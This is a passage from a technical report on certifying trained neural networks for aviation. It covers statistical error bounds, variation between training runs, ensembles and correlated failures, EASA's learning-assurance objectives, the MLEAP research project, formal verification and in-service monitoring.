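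Applying it to a neural network is harder. "No dangerous fault" is a believable claim about a short program that several people have checked line by line. A network with a measured error rate of 1% certainly has faults, so developers would have to claim instead that the rest of the system catches every dangerous one. The track record of earlier networks built in the same way is also weaker evidence if the training procedure produces a different model each time. As Kaindl and Kramer note, the industrial standard IEC 61508 includes guidance on estimating failure probabilities from past use, but only for exactly the same software, which rules out a retrained network.

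### What all of these results assume

The formulas look very different, but they share a set of assumptions:

- The inputs, or the trials, are independent of one another.
- They come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.
- The test data played no part in choosing the model, or the bound accounts for every choice. For training-data bounds, the developer fixed the class of models or the prior beforehand.
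- The reference answers are correct. If annotators mislabel 0.5% of pictures, no test can support a claimed error rate of 0.03%.
- The claim is about an average over the distribution. It sets no useful limit on the error rate in a condition that makes up a thousandth of it.

Video frames from the same runway approach are not independent, so they violate the first assumption. A test set might contain 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 approaches. If errors within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the frames give about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.2 points to roughly 9. That figure depends on an estimated correlation, so it is safer to treat each approach as a single observation, with an error rate between 0 and 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 approaches then gives a margin of 12 points.

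The effect on the rule of three is even larger. If none of the 10,000 frames produced an error, the rule supports an upper limit of 3% on the share of approaches with errors. Treating the frames as independent would give a limit of 0.03% of frames, a hundred times lower. The frames are not independent, because a fault that appears only at certain airports would show up in all the frames of an approach or in none.

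The method that Lotfi and colleagues use for dependent tokens doesn't justify the smaller number. Applied to video, it would bound the error on the next frame of the flights in the test set, given the frames before it, but an assessor wants to know the error on other flights.

More data don't help when conditions change, because the change breaks the second assumption. The standard ImageNet test set has 50,000 pictures, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about half a percentage point, or 1.3 points if we allow for a choice among a million models. But the best model's error rose by more than ten points on Recht and colleagues' new test set, because the new pictures came from a slightly different distribution.

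We can still put an upper limit on the error rate in service if we know how far the conditions can shift. If no condition is more than *k* times as common in service as in the test, the error rate in service is at most *k* times the true risk under test conditions. In the earlier low-sun example, the share of low-sun pictures rose from 5% to 30%, so *k* is 6. The limit is 6 × 2.9%, or about 17%, and the actual error rate is 7.4%. If a condition occurs in service but never in the test, *k* is infinite and there is no limit. Claims about very rare failures are the hardest to support this way, because they depend on conditions so rare that nobody knows how often they occur.

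The remedy is to collect labelled data from the new conditions and test again. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, using a separate labelled set from the new distribution removes the penalty for describing the model from the bound, leaving only a Hoeffding margin for the new data.

Even careful developers can break the assumption by accident. Kaindl and Kramer suggest a cycle in which developers compute a bound and, if it isn't good enough, add more training data, especially difficult cases. They warn that this can make the training distribution differ from the distribution in service. A bound computed from the enriched training data would then apply to a distribution with a higher proportion of difficult cases than the system meets in service. Developers can avoid this by enriching only the training set and keeping the test set representative.

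Kaindl and Kramer would also let the system refuse to answer when an input lies outside the range its training data covered, and guarantee error rates only inside that range. This narrower guarantee is easier to support. However, the part of the system that recognises unfamiliar inputs will make errors too, so it also needs testing, and its test set has to include inputs that the developers didn't think of.

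## If every training run gives a different model, what should be approved?

An error bound from a clean test set no longer applies once the developers retrain the model. An authority can approve the frozen model alone and ask for new evidence whenever the model changes, or it can ask about the training recipe as well, in particular how often a run of that recipe would produce an acceptable model.

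### The case for approving only the model

An aircraft flies with one set of weights, and a test-set bound on that model's errors holds regardless of how the developers trained it. Even if 99 other seeds would have produced worse models, that doesn't add to the installed model's errors. Similarly, a factory that scraps half its turbine blades can still sell good ones, as long as its inspectors can recognise a bad blade.

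Le and Cao found large differences in certified robustness between seeds. They reject the argument that, since a proof concerns one specific model, one might simply keep the most robust of their ten. The argument is right about proofs, though. If a verifier proves that no small disturbance changes a network's answer on a certain picture, the proof holds whatever the other nine networks do.

### The case for examining the recipe

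The factory comparison depends on inspection, but tests of a network can't confirm failure rates as low as aviation needs, so the remaining confidence has to come from the training process. When ten runs of one process differ by 83 percentage points in certified robustness, the process evidently doesn't control that property, and other properties that nobody has measured may vary as much. Le and Cao add that if a new seed alone can bring a massive improvement, there is little reason to believe that the models have learned the underlying structure of the task.

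A developer who chooses among training runs by typical performance can pick the model that fails most often. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a network that stands in for a slow physics simulation of reactor accidents. Its developers trained it with four seeds and tested all four models on the same 1,100 accident scenarios, counting a prediction as a failure if it was worse than a flat line at the scenario's average. The models failed on 35, 53, 30 and 51 scenarios. If the seeds were equally good and errors on different scenarios were independent, these counts would have a standard deviation of at most 6.4, but it is 11.5. The seeds probably do differ, though four runs are too few to be sure. The model with 53 failures had the best median fit of the four.

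The case is stronger because companies routinely retrain language models for each customer or each batch of new data, as Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) point out in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. Whoever runs the training sees every run, including the discarded ones, but the customer sees only one model and can't tell from it how often the recipe fails.

### Where the two positions meet

Both sides can accept that a properly measured error rate is valid for the frozen model, and that a retrained model needs its own test. They disagree about how much the training recipe should count toward approval when tests are weak.

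A short calculation suggests that approval should take into account how often a training recipe produces bad models. Suppose an acceptance test passes every good model but also one bad model in ten. If 20% of training runs produce a bad model, then 2.4% of the models that pass are bad. If only 1% of runs do, the figure is 0.1%. The recipe's record therefore affects how much confidence a passed test can justify, as the prior belief does in conservative Bayesian inference.

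It makes sense to approve the frozen model and treat the training recipe's record as part of the evidence for that model. The record deserves more weight when the tests are poor at detecting the failure in question or when the developers plan to retrain often.

### Choosing the best of 20 runs

Developers who train many models will want to install the one that scores highest, but its score is partly luck. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 95% and the developers score each on the same 1,000 inputs, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points, and the highest score is about 1.3 points too high.

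That figure assumes that runs make independent errors. In practice, runs often fail on the same inputs, which reduces the effect. Suppose every run gets the same 25 of the 1,000 inputs wrong, and each makes another 25 errors at random among the rest. The shared errors lower all the scores equally, so only the other 25 make the scores vary. The standard deviation drops to 0.49 points, and the winner's score is about 0.9 points too high. Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs fit this pattern. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, whereas independent errors would have given 0.23.

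The remedy is for the developers to use the validation set to choose the best of the 20 runs, then measure only that run on the sealed test set. They keep the benefit if some runs really are better, and lose only computing time if none is.

Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for the final measurement. If the developers have 1,000 labelled inputs and hold back 500 for the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5.5 points at 95% confidence. If they instead score all 20 models on the full 1,000 and apply the union bound, the margin is also 5.5 points. But the split still works if they look at the first scores and then decide to train a 21st model.

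### Safe and risky uses of seeds

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, classifies how language-processing researchers use seeds. He considers it safe to try several seeds to select a good model, to combine models with different seeds, and to measure how sensitive a recipe is to its seed. He considers it risky to fix a single seed for replicability, or to compare two kinds of model by varying only their seeds. In an illustrative sample of 85 papers, 48 used seeds in a risky way, 24 in each of these two ways.

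Bethard accepts seed selection and Le and Cao call it unsound, but they are discussing different procedures. In the papers that Bethard quotes with approval, the seed was chosen using validation data. Le and Cao object to tuning the seed after verification, which would use the same results both to choose the model and to verify it. A separate test set would resolve most of their objection, but not the worry about why the seed matters so much.

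Bethard objects to using a single fixed seed because it doesn't guarantee replicability and probably misses a better model. For an assessor, the larger problem is that one run gives hardly any information about the others. Varying only the seed is the right experiment for a recipe put forward for approval, because its other settings are fixed. Bethard also objects to comparisons that vary only the seed, because they explore a small part of what an architecture can do, but that matters less here.

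### Bounding the recipe

To bound a recipe, the developers first decide what counts as an acceptable model. Choi and colleagues call the required score the bar, *b*, and the largest acceptable share of failed runs the tolerance, *t*. The claim is then

Pr[ score(h_s) < b ] ≤ t, with the seed s drawn at random.

The rule of three applies to training runs as well as test inputs. If 5% or more of runs would fail, the chance that 59 independent runs all pass is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So if all 59 pass, the developers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs would pass.

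| Independent runs, all passing | Share of runs that would pass, at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One failure among the 59 runs lowers the guaranteed share to about 92%. Developers who want to allow one failure and still claim 95% need 93 runs. They have to set the passing standard and the number of runs beforehand and count every run, including any that crashed or looked wrong early on.

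Even without a preset bar, the same 59 runs show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs would score no lower than the worst of the 59. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing decisions on the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of runs exceed. Its experiments trained networks to locate a person in a mine using a phone's magnetic sensor. One configuration produced two separate groups of models. Its average score easily passed a test against guessing, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve.

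Choi and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They ran each of 36 training recipes 59 times to produce models that detect false answers to questions. With one recipe, most models reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing. The average fell between the two groups, at a score that almost no model had. They also checked the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models. None included a training failure rate, and only three included results from more than one run.

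The bound has two important limits. First, all 59 runs share the same training data and the same test, so a condition missing from both could make them all fail. Second, Choi and colleagues count the training data as part of the recipe, so new data make a new recipe. In their experiments, one recipe that never failed on its original task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task. Developers usually retrain because they have new data, so strictly speaking, the old evidence then applies to neither the recipe nor the model. If the new data are a small addition, it is reasonable to expect a similar failure rate, but developers should check this with a few new runs.

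### When one run is expensive

Picard's short CIFAR-10 runs took 30 seconds each, so 59 of them would take about half an hour. If each run takes a week, 59 runs take more than a year on the same machines. A developer who can do only five runs can still report them and make the modest claim in the table.

Choi and colleagues warn against assuming that scores follow a bell curve when a training recipe occasionally collapses. Under that assumption, a few runs could be used to estimate a level that nearly all runs exceed, by taking the average minus two standard deviations. The estimate fails for such a recipe because a handful of successful runs contains no evidence of the runs that collapse.

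Another way to save money is to repeat only the last stage of training. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 25 language models pretrained with different seeds, each fine-tuned with five seeds. It treats the results from each pretrained model as a cluster, so the 125 results don't count as independent. By the same reasoning, 59 fine-tunings of one pretrained model support a claim about fine-tuning that model. That is enough if the developers will keep the pretrained model, but the claim doesn't cover a new pretraining run.

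Experiments with a smaller version of the network take even less compute. But they are weak evidence about the full-size network, because Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much its runs vary.

### Comparing the outputs of runs

Developers can also check whether a new model behaves like a typical product of its recipe. Banerjee and colleagues do this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible score, they calculate what share of a model's outputs fall at or below it, which gives a rising curve from 0 to 1. They average the curves of many runs into a reference and measure the largest vertical gap between it and the new model's curve. With *N* test inputs for each curve, the gap counts as significant if it exceeds

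√( ln(2/α) / N ),

where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. For 4,000 inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is 0.036. For a million inputs it is 0.0023, so with enough data the test rejects models over differences too small to matter. This is why the researchers prefer their own measure, the share of outputs one would have to discard.

With too little data, a significance test can miss a large difference between models. Equivalence testing is better for approval. The developers state the largest difference they would accept, and the new model passes only if the data show that the real difference is smaller. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, and a small test makes the new model less likely to pass.

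### Averaging several networks

Instead of choosing one run, developers can install several and average their outputs, which is called an **ensemble**. Suppose each of *M* networks makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average has variance

(1/M²) · [ Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ² ] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

Adding networks shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose a single network locates the runway threshold with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, so σ² is 4. With ρ = 0.5, four networks give a variance of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, or a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels. An unlimited number would only bring it down to 1.4. If the errors were uncorrelated, four networks would give a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

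*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found that different initial weights and data orders make networks differ enough for averaging to work well, even when they all train on the full data set. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), five networks are clearly better than one, using more than ten adds little, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks.

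Banerjee and colleagues asked how many networks an ensemble needs before it stops depending on the training seeds. They drew 500 ensembles of each size from 800 small networks trained to separate vehicles from animals. In the table, an ensemble counts as close to the reference if at most 5% of its outputs would have to be discarded.

| Networks in the ensemble | Close to the reference (%) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test pictures on which it differs from an ensemble of 800 |
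|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.2 | 0.25 | 191 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 0.18 | 146 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 0.14 | 104 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.10 | 63 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08 | 39 |

They recommend at least 30 networks, a number that depends on their 5% cutoff. A large ensemble mostly resolves the objection about lucky seeds, because retraining it gives nearly the same result. That result can still be wrong, since averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share.

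### Why separately seeded networks fail together

Let ε(x) be the share of runs that get input x wrong. Two networks with different seeds are independent draws from the recipe, so both get x wrong with probability ε(x)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[ ε(x)² ] = e² + Var( ε(x) ),

where *e* is the average error rate. Independent failures would give e² alone. The extra term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, however carefully the developers choose their seeds. The table shows what this does to three networks that decide by majority vote, each with an error rate of 1%.

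| How the errors are spread | Two networks both wrong (%) | Majority of three wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5% of inputs each defeat 20% of runs | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2% of inputs each defeat half of the runs | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% of inputs defeat every run | 1 | 1 |

Majority voting across training runs helps only on inputs that most runs get right. If 90% of runs get an input wrong, a majority vote of three runs is wrong on it 97% of the time.

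This is consistent with Jordan's finding of independent errors, which concerns one run's errors on different pictures. Voting depends on whether two runs get the same picture wrong, and they often do. Summers and Dinneen's networks were each wrong on about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and disagreed on 10.7%, so two of them were both wrong on at least 4.6%, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent.

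The networks share the gaps and mistakes in their training data, and some inputs, such as an image of a runway in fog, may contain too little information for any of them. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image networks and found that their errors overlap most when only the initial weights differ. The overlap shrinks as the training methods diverge, and is smallest when the networks learn from different data sets. Developers who want redundancy should therefore vary the data and training methods as well as the initial weights.

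### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed. Some of the shared faults came from similar mistakes in geometry. For example, four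 programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

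Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a group of three failed on 131, though a group of three would have failed on less than one if failures were independent.

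Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Since the average across all groups was 131 failures, the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416, more than a single program did. Redundancy therefore removed either all the observed failures or, on average, none, depending on which programs were grouped together.

### Recent measurements of joint failure

Models from different companies differ in far more than their seeds, but they also often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

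*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and no group beat the best single model. Failures were most strongly correlated among programs from the same model, much like failures among networks that share a training recipe. In a medical test, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous, so a doctor who treated agreement as a sign of safety would have had no warning of them.

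*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses joint failures to define limits on a vote's accuracy that developers can measure before they choose a voting rule. A sensible vote's accuracy is at least the share of objects that every detector gets right, and at most the share that one or more detectors get right. If two detectors both find the person in an image, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, the limits are one third and two thirds.

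Redundancy can also detect errors rather than outvote them. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and backup procedures take over. A runway system could similarly return control to the pilot when its networks disagree. It would then be dangerous only when the networks agree on a wrong answer, though it would also interrupt some approaches where one network was right. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) confirms that networks in an ensemble disagree more on data unlike their training data, which is where a warning is most useful.

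Developers can't calculate how much protection this gives by multiplying the networks' failure rates, so they have to measure it. But they can't measure it directly at the failure rates aviation requires. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace measurement.

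### What evidence survives retraining

Retraining doesn't cancel all the work behind an approval. What carries over depends on what each piece of evidence was about.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements, ODD, checks on the existing data | Still valid; new data need the same checks |
| Tests of the program that runs the network | Still valid if the network's structure and the hardware are unchanged |
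| The sealed test set | Usable again if earlier results on it did not guide the changes |
| The share of runs that pass | Valid for the same data and settings only |
| Error rates, robustness proofs, failure-free flight hours | Apply to the old model only |

The evidence in the last row is the most expensive to produce. Medical-device regulators let manufacturers agree on some updates with them in advance, as this report explains later, but the manufacturer still has to test each new model.

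A comparison with the old model can save part of that work. For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a picture contains a runway, the two models' true risks differ only through the inputs on which they disagree:

R(new) − R(old) = Pr[new wrong, old right] − Pr[old wrong, new right].

Suppose the models disagree on 1% of 100,000 frames from recorded flights. Annotators then have to label only those 1,000 frames, which takes less than six hours at 20 seconds each. They can also see which frames the new model gets wrong and the old one got right. If the old model's error rate is well established, adding the measured difference gives an estimate of the new model's error rate. The margin of error has to allow for correlation between frames from the same landing approach. If a claim about the old model concerns failures too rare to appear in the recordings, the comparison can't establish that it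 also holds for the new model.

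## What do aviation authorities require?

The European regulator, EASA, wants evidence about both the frozen model and the training that produced it. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024) lists numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Several concern overfitting and variation between training runs.

None of these objectives is binding. EASA describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and doesn't promise approval to a company that meets them. But it may refer to them when agreeing with a company on how a project will show compliance. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). It excludes models that continue to learn in service, which EASA won't accept at this stage.

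### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the finished code and back up through the tests that check each level. In two joint reports, published in 2020 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean adapted the V to trained models. Their version is a W, with one dip for training the model and another for converting it to on-board software. The second report, *CoDANN II*, also covers uncertainty estimates and inputs unlike the training data. In 2021, EASA called generalisation to unseen operational data the main challenge for learning assurance (Aviation Today, 2021).

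For the runway system, the process would go as follows:

1. The developers derive requirements for the network from those for the aircraft, and define its ODD. They also specify how accurate the annotations must be and how independent the three data sets must be.
2. They collect, annotate and split the pictures, and check that these cover the ODD in realistic proportions.
3. Before training, they record the network's design, the method for setting its initial weights, and the levels of bias, variance and stability they will accept. They also state a generalisation bound.
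4. They train candidate networks, keep the training curves and compare the candidates on the validation set.
5. They measure the chosen network's error on the test set, and check its stability and robustness. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They freeze the weights and convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They repeat the test-set measurement on the converted network and explain any differences.
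8. They confirm that the data covered the whole ODD and that no check is missing.
9. They verify the complete system by conventional methods.

Developers look for overfitting in steps 4 and 5 by comparing errors on the training, validation and test sets. They examine training variation in the same two steps. When they choose a type of network, they have to show that its training is reproducible, and after training they have to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm.

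EASA expects developers to go back and forth between steps. It warns that changing the data or settings after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case they need a new one. For safety-related systems, the test set must share no data point with the training and validation sets. Neighbouring video frames count as different data points, so a random split of frames would satisfy this rule but still leak information between the sets. Developers can prevent this by requiring a split by flight or airport in step 1.

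The final checks include performance figures for every pair of ODD parameters. If the ODD has ten parameters, such as sun angle and visibility, each divided into five ranges, the 45 pairs give 1,125 combinations to cover. Covering all ten parameters at once would take nearly 10 million. Testing pairs is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

This whole process depends on the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a November 2025 preprint, criticizes EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a method.

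### The objectives on generalisation and stability

The table lists the objectives most relevant to overfitting and training randomness. SL stands for supervised learning, which is training on examples with known answers.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Method EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Learning theory, or a large separate test set |
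| LM-07-SL | Account for the bias-variance trade-off when selecting the model family, and give "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process" | Estimates from held-out or resampled data |
| LM-08 | Ensure that the chosen model's estimated bias and variance meet the levels set in advance | Mean and variance of the training error |
| LM-11 | "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Study of changes in the training data, and possibly of random initial weights |
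| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across the whole ODD | Tests with small input disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" | Recorded evidence that the bounds hold |

EASA sets no numerical limits for any of these. Applicants propose their own acceptable levels and justify them for the intended use.

### Can anyone supply the bounds?

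An obvious objection to LM-04 is that theory can't yet supply useful bounds from the training data of a large network. EASA concedes most of this. It writes that such bounds are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The example in its paper uses the VC dimension *d*, a measure of what a class of models can fit:

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

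For the runway network, *d* is probably at least the number of weights, 2.25 million, and *n* is about 170,000 training images. The logarithm of 2n/d is then negative, so the formula gives no answer. A margin of 5 percentage points would require about 8 billion independent images. At 20 seconds per image, one person working nonstop would need about 5,000 years to annotate them.

EASA replies that applicants can use a bound that is computed from test data and doesn't depend on the model's complexity. However, this requires a large test set as well as a training set. The bound works well for ordinary error rates, but it doesn't help with failure rates as low as one per billion hours.

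It also weakens LM-14. If developers compute the bound from the test set and then check it against the same set, the check can't fail. They would need to compute the bound from one group of flights and check it on another.

EASA expects bounds to be even harder to provide when the training data have no labels. Partly for that reason, it limits its guidance on such training to components at assurance level D, on a scale where A is the most demanding.

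### What counts as reproducible training

EASA seems to want more than repeatability in LM-07-SL, because it links reproducibility to low variance. A recorded seed should therefore not be enough.

EASA suggests several methods, including k-fold sampling, in which developers divide the data into *k* parts and train *k* models, each without one of the parts. This also provides useful evidence about training randomness, because even a tiny change in training can produce a different model. The *k* models will probably differ about as much as models trained with different seeds, plus any effect of the missing data. EASA's advice to avoid complex models because of their variance is less convincing. In Neal and colleagues' experiments, variance fell as networks grew wider.

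A more serious problem with LM-08 is that EASA measures the chosen model's variance as the variance of its error on the training data, rather than the variance between models. Suppose every run produces a network that is off by 1 pixel on half of the training pictures and by 3 pixels on the other half. The variance under LM-08 is 1, although the runs don't differ. A network that has memorised random labels has zero error on every training example, so its bias and variance under LM-08 are both zero. Developers need the comparison between models in LM-07-SL to notice either case.

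EASA's objective LM-11 comes closest to addressing whether another training run would have been as safe. EASA mentions replaced data points, noise and labelling errors as sources of instability, and says applicants "may" also consider random initial weights, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings. A developer could therefore meet the wording without changing the seed. EASA doesn't say how many runs to do. An applicant who takes the objective seriously could report the share of runs that pass a preset standard.

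LM-12, by contrast, concerns how one frozen model reacts to small changes in its input. The ten digit-recognition networks that Le and Cao trained differed greatly in how they reacted to such changes, so evidence about one network can't be used for another.

### Reusing an approved model

EASA also sets out which objectives apply again when a developer reuses or updates an approved model.

| Change | New data work | Objectives on bounds, variance and stability |
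|---|---|---|
| New location, such as another airport | Yes | Apply again |
| New task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | Apply again |
| New version of the training software | None expected | Apply again |
| New on-board computer | None expected | No change expected |

The third row makes sense because retraining with a new software version can give a different model even if the data and seed stay the same. A new on-board computer doesn't change the weights, so developers repeat only the checks on the converted network.

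When applicants fine-tune an existing network for a new task, all the learning objectives apply again. For a model bought from another company, applicants may rely on the seller's documentation for several of these objectives, including LM-07-SL and LM-11, if that documentation is good enough. Documentation for public models may seldom be good enough, since Choi and colleagues found that descriptions of these models hardly ever include results from repeated runs.

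### What happened when researchers tried it

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. According to EASA's slides (2024), it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding. Its members were the risk consultancy Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their conclusions do not bind EASA.

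The team worked on three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% wrong words despite noise and accents;
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy;
- replacing the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft, with 45 trained models.

*MLEAP*, the May 2024 final summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports that generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but that results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across network designs, so the team could not generalise from a single method. The summary warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation and could mislead a developer who uses them to choose between models. EASA's own research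 project therefore supports the objection to LM-04.

Galibert and colleagues recommend statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction as additional evidence. In conformal prediction, a program gives a range of answers instead of one, and uses held-back data to make the range wide enough to contain the truth in, say, 95% of cases. This guarantee is useful but relies on the usual assumption that the held-back data resemble the data the program receives in service.

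They also ask what 95% accuracy means for an aircraft inspector. A detector that misses 50 of 1,000 damaged spots has the same overall accuracy whether the 50 are scattered or are all lightning strikes on one type of surface, but the difference matters a great deal to the inspector.

Judging the data was also hard. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and found no tool that could isolate even some of them. Every method needed expert interpretation, and the ones they tried on speech gave no helpful results. Completeness and representativeness can also conflict, because a representative data set contains few examples of rare conditions, and a network needs more to learn them properly. Developers can avoid this conflict by adding examples of rare conditions to the training set but not the test set.

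The team compared three families of methods for stability and robustness. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods calculate metrics on test data, and formal methods provide mathematical proofs.

| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
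| Robustness in extreme cases | Specific scenarios only | Suitable | Together with statistics |
| Which states the whole system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

The first row matters most for training randomness. Formal tools can't analyse the stability of training because the training algorithm is probably too large for them. The remaining option is statistical analysis, which here requires training many models and comparing them. An applicant who can't train the model repeatedly therefore has little evidence to offer for LM-11.

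### What formal methods can prove

One formal method, **abstract interpretation**, follows a whole set of inputs through the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, and disturbances can put *a* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A program calculates such a range for every unit, up to the output. If the final range contains only acceptable answers, this proves that no disturbance of that size causes an error.

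The ranges can be much wider than necessary. If *a* lies between 0 and 1, *a* − *a* is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network is unsafe. More detailed descriptions of the set give tighter ranges but take more computation, so precision falls as networks grow.

Another formal method, reachability analysis, checks a system over a series of decisions. It calculates all the positions an aircraft could reach after one decision, uses them as the starting set for the next decision, and checks whether any of them is dangerous. This suits a system such as ACAS Xu, whose commands affect its later inputs.

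EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Galibert and colleagues write that their experiments confirmed and extended its findings. In a concept paper a year after ForMuLA, EASA called formal methods promising for showing robustness, but limited to local evaluations in current research. The MLEAP team likewise found that most proofs are local, except for some models with very few inputs. The team has some commercial interest in formal methods, since its member Numalis sells a verification tool based on abstract interpretation.

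A "local" proof covers one input and slightly disturbed versions of it. Proofs for 1,000 runway pictures rule out errors on slightly disturbed versions of those pictures, but not on a picture of a different runway. Extending the result to other pictures requires the same statistical argument as any other test result, and the same independent and representative data. Proofs can improve the evidence about each tested picture. EASA also suggests using formal tools to search for inputs that the network gets wrong, which developers can then add to the training data.

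### Monitoring in service

Because tests before approval leave so much uncertainty, EASA also wants the system to run checks in the aircraft. It should check that its inputs lie inside the ODD, in both range and distribution. It should also check that its outputs stay within the expected performance limits, and that its confidence in those outputs is high enough. EASA wants the results recorded.

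A range is easy to check when the aircraft can measure the quantity. The runway system could compare the sun's height with its 5-degree limit and switch itself off when the sun is lower. But an unfamiliar airport can be inside every stated limit and still look unlike anything in the training data. Changes in distribution are harder to detect because they can't be seen in a single picture. If the share of low-sun approaches rises from 5% to 30%, each one is still inside the ODD, and only records from many flights will show the change.

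A model's confidence estimates need separate evidence that they are accurate. The runway system overestimated its uncertainty relative to its actual errors. This is safer than underestimating it, because the monitor would miss errors reported with high confidence, but frequent overestimates will interrupt good approaches.

A monitor makes the system safer, but proving a very low rate of undetected errors takes as many trials as it would without one. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 independent pictures and the monitor flags all 100. By the rule of three, the monitor could still miss up to about 3% of errors. With an error rate of 1%, up to 0.03% of pictures could have an undetected error, the same limit as for a network that made no errors on 10,000 pictures. A check that uses other information, such as satellite navigation, is more likely to catch errors that the networks share,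 but developers still have to measure how often the check and the networks fail together.

EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data. Operators use them to manage the safety of their flights, the applicant uses them to follow the system's performance in service, and accident investigators use them to reconstruct events. The applicant's use is the most relevant to overfitting. EASA gives the example of inputs drifting from the original assumptions about the ODD, which harms generalisation. Service records also show how often each condition occurs, which lets developers correct their estimate of the true risk.

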